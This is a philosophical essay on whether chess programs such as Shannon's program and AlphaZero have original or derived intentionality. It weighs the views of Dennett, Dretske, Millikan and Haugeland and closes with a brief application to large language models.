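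### Two objections from biology

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, is willing to overlook natural selection's lack of plans. He asks whether selection explains human intentionality the way a programmer explains a computer's.

According to the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, natural selection can't explain why a particular creature has the traits it has, because selection only eliminates. Suppose a mutation gives an animal sharper eyesight, while her brother lacks it and dies young. If she later has a daughter with eyes like her own, the daughter sees well because the mutation occurred and she inherited it, not because her uncle died.

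Nanay presents this as a controversial argument and not as a refutation of Dennett. He notes that Karen Neander, another philosopher of biology, thinks selection can help to explain traits if it is cumulative, so that later changes build on earlier ones. A simple calculation supports her. Suppose that sharp eyesight needs ten changes and that each has a chance of one in a thousand at any birth. The chance that all ten will appear together in a single birth is

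(1/1000)^10 = 10^−30

But if each change spreads through the population before the next one appears, each new change takes only about a thousand births on average, plus however many it takes to spread. Selection matters because it increases the number of animals in which the next change would be useful. Nanay says that even if Sober is right about individuals, selection might still explain why a trait is common in a population, and Dennett doesn't need more than that.

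Nanay's other objection, which doesn't depend on Sober being right, is that derivation requires more than a partial explanation. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it this morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from that. The fact that someone designed corkscrews to open bottles is enough to explain why a particular corkscrew has that function. To explain why your heart has the function of pumping blood, we have to say that selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping blood, and also that yours is the same type of thing as they were.

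Nanay doesn't think Dennett can explain what makes two traits the same type. Shape can't explain it, because a fish's heart is shaped differently from yours and a deformed heart is still a heart. Common descent can't either, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related by descent but are different types of trait. Defining a heart as something whose function is to pump blood would be circular, because we would be using its function to explain its function. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours isn't, but adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

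This seems too strict, since it would also prevent biologists from saying that natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood. Dennett could avoid the circle by starting with a line of inherited organs and asking what each generation did that helped their owners to have offspring. In the line that led to your heart, the answer has long been pumping blood, while in the line that led to the eagle's wing, it changed from walking to flying. We can find this out without using the word "function", and then apply the word to the effect that has recently kept the line going. Nanay might object that "recently" is vague, but that would only make some functions vague, which Dennett already accepts.

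Nanay says that a computer's intentionality is derived if the programmer's work is enough to explain it. This is true of Shannon's program, since Shannon decided what each of the 64 numbers stood for. In Stockfish, a modern chess engine, people chose the network's task, but nobody decided what the numbers inside it stand for. The choice of task may not be enough to explain everything the network represents, if it represents anything.

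### If someone had designed us

Dennett imagines that far-sighted engineers have been redesigning plants and animals throughout the history of life. He thinks that if they hid their work well enough, biologists might be unable to tell it from the work of natural selection. He uses this story to show how little a design may reveal about its history, but it also helps us judge his argument about derived intentionality.

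Suppose we learned that visitors from another planet had designed the human brain and left their signature in our DNA. (NovaGene, a biotechnology company in Houston, adopted a policy of writing its name into the DNA of its products.) We would be astonished, but we would still believe that people had thoughts of their own. A chess player's worry about her bishop would still be about her bishop, whatever the visitors had wanted human brains for.

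If so, a thing may owe all its abilities to a designer without getting the content of its thoughts from the designer's thoughts. That undermines the first premise of Dennett's argument, that anything people build has only derived intentionality. The story of the robot then gives us a reason to doubt that the robot's intentionality has to be derived, rather than a reason to think that ours is.

The two-bitser is different because only people's purposes make quarters right and balboas wrong. The robot can make mistakes that don't depend on anyone's purposes in this way. If it takes a mirage for a lake, it will find no water there and will have to change its plans or run out of water. Its designer's notes might help explain why it made the mistake, but we could see the mistake without them.

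By 1990 Dennett held that neither the inventor nor the user of a thing has the final say about what it is for. Someone may try to make an alarm clock and produce something useful only as a paperweight. Scholars decided that an elaborate set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck was a model of the planets because it would have been an accurate one. Dennett says that a robot may change so much in response to its surroundings that its designers no longer understand it, and that we may then interpret its states better than they can. If the robot's behavior can outweigh its designers' interpretation of its states, those states don't get their meaning simply from what the designers had in mind.

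Dennett's view is more persuasive as a claim about degree. Many possible creatures and machines fall between the vending machine and the human being, in a series whose states depend less and less on outsiders for their meaning. There may be no point in the series where a wholly new kind of meaning appears, which is a good reason not to expect a sharp line. But the two ends can still differ, just as Latin and Italian are different languages even though one changed gradually into the other.

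### A goal that people chose

People gave the chess computer its goal of winning. If human intentionality were derived in the same way, the goal's origin would not settle whether the computer wants to win. Natural selection gave us our desire for food, and we certainly want to eat, but the two-bitser's intentionality is also derived, and few people think that it wants quarters.

If the difference is one of degree, the chess computer is closer to the vending machine than the robot is, at least in the goals it can have. It can adopt smaller goals that no programmer chose for it, such as giving up a pawn to open a line for its rook. But it can't decide that something matters more than winning, and if it started playing to lose, the cause would probably be someone changing a setting. The robot, by contrast, could abandon the sleeper for some other cause, just as people can decide not to have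 children.

If the argument shows only that artefacts aren't excluded, it doesn't matter much who chose the goal. Parents who long for a champion may push their daughter into chess, and she may come to want to win as much as they do. They caused her desire, but it is now hers. To find out whether a chess program could have a goal of its own in that sense, we need to know whether anything besides people's purposes makes it a mistake for the program to score a lost position as a win. Losing a game doesn't harm the program, whereas swallowing pellets all day harms a frog. But developers discard versions of a program that lose too often and adjust a network whose scores are inaccurate, so the numbers that remain are there partly because they worked in the past.

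## Whether a chess program could acquire original intentionality

Developers who keep the winning versions of a chess program and throw away the others give its states a history of selection, somewhat as natural selection did for the frog's eye. That history might supply the standard of correctness that the vending machine got from its owners. Fred Dretske thought a state needs a history of learning to be about something in its own right, and Ruth Millikan thought it needs a history of selection. John Haugeland thought nothing could have thoughts about chess without a commitment to the rules.

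Whether a chess program could acquire original intentionality may depend on the program. Shannon decided what each number on his board stood for and how much each piece was worth. AlphaZero's developers at DeepMind gave it only the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights.

### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself. In each position, the network produced a probability for every move and a score between −1 and +1 for the player whose turn it was, and a search used these to choose a move. When a game ended, a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The training procedure then adjusted the network's weights to bring each position's score closer to the game's result, and the move probabilities closer to the search's choices.

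The procedure measured the error in a score by subtracting it from the result and squaring the difference. Suppose that in a hundred games from the same position, the player to move wins 70, draws 20 and loses 10. If the network gives that position the score v, the average error is

0.7(1 − v)² + 0.2v² + 0.1(−1 − v)²

This comes to 0.6 if the score is 1 and 0.8 if the score is 0. It is lowest, at 0.44, when the score is 0.6, which is the average result. Training therefore pushes each score towards the average result of games from that position. Most positions come up only once, so the network has to find features that many positions share, without being told which features matter.

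### Dretske on learning

In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske argued that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to rational agents, because they have no access to the meanings of their own symbols. If a symbol's meaning depends only on our purposes, he thought, we can ignore that meaning when we ask what the machine itself is doing. If we announced that a 4 in Shannon's program stood for a bishop, the program would still make the same moves. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske similarly denied that computers doing arithmetic deal with numerical information in the true sense, because symbols are information only if they are relevant to whatever is manipulating them.

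The meaning of the 4 affects what the program does, but only through Shannon's thoughts. He wrote instructions for moving the 4 along ranks and files because it stood for a rook. Dretske wanted a case in which what a state indicates shapes behaviour without anyone having to think about what it indicates.

Dretske started with a doorbell. Normally its ringing means that someone is pressing the button, much as smoke means fire. Dretske calls this natural meaning, and it can never be false. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ringing doesn't mean that someone is pressing the button, although it is supposed to. Dretske didn't think natural meaning was enough. In a passage Egan quotes in *How to think about mental content*, he says that a system that gets things right has "something approximating meaning" only if it can also get them wrong. The doorbell can get things wrong only because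 people gave it the function of indicating that someone is pressing the button.

Dretske thought that learning could give a state a job without help from anyone's purposes. Suppose a bird eats an orange butterfly and is sick. Some state of its brain occurs whenever it sees such a butterfly, and after a few bad meals that state makes it turn away. On Dretske's account, this happens in three steps:

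1. A state occurs when a certain thing is present, and so indicates it.
2. Learning gives the state control over some behaviour because of what it indicates.
3. The state now has the job of indicating that thing, and is wrong if it occurs without it.

Shannon's program fails at the second step. It would still fail if it adjusted the penalty for doubled pawns after each game, because it would learn only how much doubled pawns matter. Shannon would still have decided that a certain number represents how many doubled pawns there are.

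AlphaZero does much better. Probes suggest that some of its activations carry information about threats of checkmate. Suppose a pattern of activations occurs mostly when there is such a threat, but at first has no effect on the score. Players facing these threats keep losing, so training connects the pattern to a low score. The pattern then helps control AlphaZero's moves because of what it indicates, although no one at DeepMind chose it for that purpose.

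Dennett described the survival robot to Dretske, who replied that people could in principle create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created. However well the engineers foresaw the robot's surroundings, the functions they built in would only be assigned ones, though the robot could acquire others by learning.

### When the whistle blows

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between learning and use, and doubted that there is one. While the bird is learning, its state has no settled function yet and so can't be wrong, but afterwards it can. Without such a line, we could always say that the state was responding to a wider range of things. If AlphaZero's pattern also occurred in training when a position merely resembled a mating threat, perhaps it indicates "a threat or something that looks like one", and is never wrong.

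AlphaZero's learning period did have a definite end. DeepMind stopped the training after 700,000 updates, and the weights stayed fixed from then on. But the developers could have stopped a few minutes earlier or later, and it is hard to believe that a state incapable of error at one moment could be wrong at the next because somebody had switched off the training. During training, the procedure constantly compared the network's scores with game results and corrected the network, which it no longer did afterwards. If the network can be wrong only after training, none of those corrections corrected a mistake.

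Dretske could give up the line between training and later use, and ask which past cases explain why the pattern lowers the score. Suppose that in training the pattern occurred 90 times with a real threat and 10 times with a harmless position that looked similar. The 90 threats led to lost games, which strengthened the connection between the pattern and a lower score. The 10 harmless positions didn't, and if all 100 had been harmless, there would have been no reason for the connection to form. So the pattern has the job of indicating threats, and it was already wrong 10 times during training. This answer works only if the two kinds of case had different effects. If the lookalikes had led to losses just as often, the training would give no reason to say that the pattern indicates threats rather than "threats or lookalikes".

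Fodor also pointed out that Dretske's account leaves no room for innate representations. Dretske accepted this, and said he didn't think there were any innate concepts or beliefs. He thought beliefs explain only learned behaviour.

The requirement that a system acquire its contents through its own learning is awkward for software. Someone who downloads a trained engine such as Leela gets a copy that has never learned anything itself. If only the network that was trained has states with content, two identical files differ in whether their states are about threats. It is more sensible to say that the copy inherits its contents from the original, but then it is unclear why a newly hatched bird couldn't inherit contents from its ancestors.

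### Millikan's proper functions

In Millikan's theory, a thing can inherit its proper function, which depends on what earlier things of its kind did that led to there being more of them. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilize eggs, because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm exist today. A state can therefore have a function that it usually fails to perform. A downloaded chess engine can also inherit a function, since people copied it from an engine that played well.

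A thing can also get its function from whatever produced it. A chameleon on a patterned carpet may turn a colour that no chameleon has been before. The new colour's function is to match the carpet, because the function of the skin mechanism that produced it is to match whatever the animal is sitting on. Millikan calls this a derived proper function. Tools also have derived proper functions, which come from their makers' purposes.

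Something can have a derived proper function without having derived intentionality. Shannon's purposes were about chess, so the numbers in his program have derived intentionality. The mechanism in the chameleon's skin isn't about anything, so things that get their function from it don't get intentionality from it too. AlphaZero resembles both cases, because its training procedure is a tool that people made for a purpose, but it fits the network to the game much as the skin mechanism fits the chameleon to the carpet.

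*Back from the Drawing Board* (Dennett 1993) quotes Millikan's rule for finding the content of a representation, which is to ask what the surroundings would have to be like for the representation's consumer (whatever uses it) to use it in the normal way. The consumer of AlphaZero's scores is its search, which favours moves that lead to better scores. This has helped AlphaZero win because positions with better scores did produce better results. A score of 0.6 therefore means, roughly, that games from that position have an average result of 0.6.

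By this rule, a score of 0.6 for a fortress is a mistake if games from that position always end in a draw, even though the player with more pieces usually wins from similar positions. The rule is less helpful if there is a forced win that AlphaZero never finds. A score of 0 is then true if it is about the results of games between players like AlphaZero, but false if it is about perfect play. The first interpretation fits the training better, because the results of AlphaZero's own games shaped the scores.

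### Whether training is a kind of selection

Millikan's account may not apply to AlphaZero if its training isn't selection. Nanay gives the philosopher David Hull's definition of selection as "repeated cycles of replication and environmental interaction", in which the interaction causes some things to leave more copies than others. We can compare AlphaZero's training with an evolutionary method that developers could have used instead:

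| | Evolutionary method | AlphaZero's training |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in each round | A hundred slightly different ones | One |
| Source of the changes | Chance | A calculation of what would reduce the error |
| Effect of the results | Developers copy the winners and delete the rest | The results determine how the one network changes |
| Do the changes build up? | Yes | Yes |

Only the evolutionary method fits Hull's definition. AlphaZero had no competitors that were copied less often. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, came closer to fitting the definition, because a new version replaced the old one only after winning at least 55% of the games in a match against it. DeepMind dropped these matches for AlphaZero. It would be strange if AlphaZero's states lacked content because of that decision.

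Millikan could use a broader idea of selection, on which a feature has a function if it is there now because of what it did before. A connection in AlphaZero's network meets this condition if it survived because it brought the network's scores closer to the results of games. Some kinds of selection explain only why one candidate remains. In Nanay's example of a pool of clay crystals, the fastest-growing crystal takes over without itself changing, which explains why it is the only kind left but not how it came to grow so fast. Similarly, picking the best of a hundred finished programs explains why someone has that program, but not why it plays well. AlphaZero's training does help to explain why it plays well, since each update started from what the earlier ones had achieved.

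### A goal from people and contents from no one

DeepMind decided that a win would count as +1. If the developers had reversed the sign, the same procedure would have trained AlphaZero to get itself checkmated. AlphaZero would still have needed states that respond to threats of checkmate, but it would have used them to seek such threats instead of avoiding them. The developers chose the goal, but they didn't decide which features of a position the network would detect.

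A chess program can be compared to a truffle dog, which people breed and train to find truffles they can sell, though the dog may have no interest in eating them. That the dog's sense of smell is about truffles does not seem to depend on its owner's interpretation. If the dog digs where there is no truffle, it is wrong about what is in the ground, whether or not anyone is watching.

The intentionality of AlphaZero's final score is partly derived, because DeepMind set the score's scale when it decided how to count wins and losses, and people can read the score by that convention. No such convention exists for the patterns inside the network. A critic who says their contents are still derived, because the network exists only to serve people's purposes, confuses what caused the contents with what they consist in. A belief that a person got from a friend is still that person's own.

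The comparison with the dog is limited. The dog already wants the food the trainer gives it as a reward, but AlphaZero didn't want anything before people defined a win, and it doesn't benefit from winning. Dretske required symbols to be relevant to whatever manipulates them. A threat of checkmate is relevant to AlphaZero's score, but it is much less clear that anything is relevant to AlphaZero itself. Learning and selection seem to show at most that some of its states are about the game, not that it cares about the outcome.

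### A machine with no history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact double of him out of other matter. The double walks to his house and appears to write philosophy. Millikan accepts that such a double would have no beliefs because it has the wrong history, a conclusion many people find incredible.

The chess version of the Swampman thought experiment replaces the swamp with a faulty disk. Suppose random errors fill the disk with exactly the numbers in AlphaZero's trained network, and someone connects it to the same search program. The resulting program plays the same moves as AlphaZero, and researchers who change its activations get the same results. An opponent who assumes it has seen a threat of checkmate can predict its moves as well as she could predict AlphaZero's. Yet no learning or selection has given its states a function. If those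 states mean nothing, meaning appears to make no difference to what the program does.

Dretske has a partial answer. A fridge light comes on because someone opened the door, and opening the door has that effect because somebody wired it that way. Similarly, a pattern in AlphaZero's network lowers the score now because the network connects the two, and that connection exists because the pattern used to indicate threats. The accidental machine has the same connection, but not for that reason. So the history explains how AlphaZero came to work as it does, though an opponent mostly wants to know what the machine will do next.

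History also helps us identify faults. If one number in a copy of AlphaZero's network is wrong and the copy gives away its queen, we can call the copy faulty because it differs from the network DeepMind trained. If the disk errors had produced the faulty version instead, there would be no correct version for it to differ from. But the accidental machine would still have some standards. Its search could find that a position with a high score is lost, and it would then change its move, which looks like correcting a mistake even on the machine's first day.

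The accidental machine would soon have a history if people kept it because it played well. Millikan could then say that its states had acquired functions, as the vending machine's state did when someone in Panama put the machine to use. But we would have to say that the chess machine's states meant nothing in the first game and something in a later one, although it played both in the same way. This is a serious objection to requiring a history for any content at all. It is easier to accept that history helps determine which content a state has when the machine's present behaviour leaves this open.

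### Haugeland on what makes a rook

A bottle cap can serve as a rook if the players agree to move it like one. In "Pattern and Being" and "Truth and Rule-Following", Haugeland argued that chess pieces and moves exist only when players hold the game to certain standards. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical study of his view, explains that he thought players use what he calls mundane skills to recognize pieces, move them and notice a check, and constitutive skills to tell whether what is happening follows the rules.

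Haugeland thought that mistakes are possible only when the two kinds of skill work together. Suppose a player sees a bishop on a light square and later sees the same bishop on a dark one. Neither observation on its own shows a mistake. But a bishop always stays on squares of one colour, so she must have misidentified the piece or the square, or someone has knocked the table and moved the piece. If ten other observations agree with the second, together they can show that the first was mistaken.

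This works only if she insists on the rule. If she dropped the rule about bishops whenever it conflicted with what she saw, no observation could ever count against another. Haugeland therefore says that taking a stance towards something involves a commitment. When things don't accord with the standards, a committed player won't tolerate it. She finds out what went wrong and puts it right, or she gives up the game. His case against the chess program is then:

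1. Only something that holds the play to the rules can be about chess pieces in its own right.
2. Holding the play to the rules requires caring whether it accords with them.
3. A chess program doesn't care whether moves are legal or games are won.
4. So a chess program isn't really playing chess, and its states aren't about chess pieces in their own right.

Thinking about chess pieces doesn't seem to require caring about winning. A bored child who plays only because her father insists is still playing chess, and she knows which piece is her queen. A cheat who slips a captured queen back onto the board isn't committed to the rules, but he is certainly thinking about a queen. Haugeland could answer that the cheat relies on other people's commitment, since his trick works only if his opponent takes the rules seriously. If so, a thinker needn't be committed to the rules as long as others are,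 and a program could rely on its opponents in the same way.

### Dennett's thinner notion of recognition

Haugeland's "Pattern and Being" criticized Dennett for treating a pattern sometimes as something an observer can recognize and sometimes as something that exists whether or not anyone is looking. Dennett replied that his mathematical definition already connects the two. Under it, any sequence that isn't random contains a pattern that some possible observer could recognize, even if the only such observer is the whole universe. He added that by recognition he had meant "mere discrimination and differential reaction", and that a more modest or technical word might have been better.

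In that sense, a program recognizes a knight fork (a knight's attack on two pieces at once) if it responds to forks differently from other positions. It doesn't have to care about forks, and it may not need a separate state for each piece involved. Dennett points out that a reader can recognize the word "boat" from its context before she can make out the letter "b", although the word consists only of letters.

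Haugeland's best answer is that a reaction by itself is never mistaken, since we can always widen the description of what it is a reaction to. If a frog snaps at a pellet, for example, we can say it was reacting to small moving objects rather than to flies. But Dennett also asks what the reaction is for, and if a program's response to forks has a function, the response can be wrong. They still disagree about whether a function can supply the standard for being right or wrong, or whether the program must hold itself to one.

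### A program that rejects illegal moves

Most chess programs won't accept an illegal move. If a player tries to move her bishop like a knight, it jumps back to where it was. In 2006 someone wrote to the website AskPhilosophers to suggest that computer chess therefore has no rules. On this view, some things happen and others don't, as with laws of nature, and nobody is following a convention. The philosopher George (2006) wasn't sure that any of the reasons given for this view were convincing.

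The writer has a point about the simplest programs. According to Haugeland, a game must exclude some things that players could recognize if they happened. If the bishop on the screen always jumps back after an illegal move, an illegal position never arises, so the program never has to do anything about one.

A program with a camera and a mechanical arm is different, because someone can physically slide its bishop from c1 to d1. One such program might accept the new position and play on. Another might compare it with the previous position, work out that no legal move leads from one to the other, and look again in case the camera was wrong. If the bishop was still on d1, the program could ask its opponent to put it back, and stop playing if the opponent refused. This second program has both of Haugeland's kinds of skill, because it tests its observations against the rules and either gets the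 problem fixed or gives up the game.

AlphaZero's network can assign a probability to an illegal move, but the surrounding program sets that probability to zero and scales up the probabilities of the legal moves. If the network gives 0.5 to an illegal move and 0.3 and 0.2 to two legal ones, the legal moves end up with 0.6 and 0.4. The network doesn't have to learn to reject illegal moves, because another part of the program removes them.

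AlphaZero does check its own evaluations, but against a different kind of standard. If the network scores a position at 0.4 but the search finds that every line leads to about −0.8, they can't both be right about how the position will turn out. AlphaZero then acts on the search, and during training it also adjusts the network. This resembles the way several observations can overrule one, but AlphaZero never has to decide whether to insist on the rules or give up the game.

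Haugeland could say that even the program with the arm doesn't care, since its owner could delete the check and it wouldn't mind. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on his work, likewise holds that genuine rule-following requires resilience. An engineer could try to provide this by making the program restore the check or refuse to play without it. Haugeland makes a related claim that a machine must have what he calls "ego involvement" to understand talk about people. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) replies that something can simulate ego involvement without having it. If that is right, a program could act as though it minded illegal moves without minding them.

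This makes the condition difficult to test and creates a problem for Haugeland. He had said that original intentionality must depend on a thing's structure and on how it would behave. Caring must then depend on these too, so he needs more than the fact that something is a program to deny that it cares. He has to say what kind of structure it lacks. *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview (Haugeland and Pagondiotis), gives some idea of what he had in mind. He thought that human intelligence involves being able to distinguish what one ought to do from what one has been told to do, and to abandon a theory that doesn't fit what one observes. The program with the arm can resign a game, but it can't judge whether its instructions are good.

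Chess may also be an unusually favourable case for Haugeland. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that he treats the standards for a kind of thing as true by definition, so that changing them means changing the game. This is plausible for chess, because a piece that moves differently isn't a bishop, but much less plausible for cats. If all cats turned out to be robots, cats would still exist, and we would have been wrong about them. The same objection applies to belief. If being rational were part of the definition of belief, as moving diagonally is part of the definition of a bishop, nobody could have inconsistent beliefs. So even if Haugeland is right that a program can't think about bishops without a commitment to the rules, it doesn't follow that a machine needs a similar commitment to think about anything else.

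### The same tests for language models

Grindrod has used Millikan's theory to argue that the sentences of large language models are about things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports his view that the models produce words by exploiting a mapping between their internal states and the world, which is enough to give the words truth conditions. Freire and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the models use the mapping intentionally, so it can't justify ascribing mental properties to them. The objection seems right, since words already have functions that come from generations of speakers, and a printed sentence can be true without the printer believing it. Dretske's test applies to the models' internal states. Training might give some of these states the function of indicating things in the world, but a model that learns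 to predict text might need only to indicate what people are likely to write. Haugeland would ask whether a model that withdraws a false statement does so because the statement is false or because the user complained.
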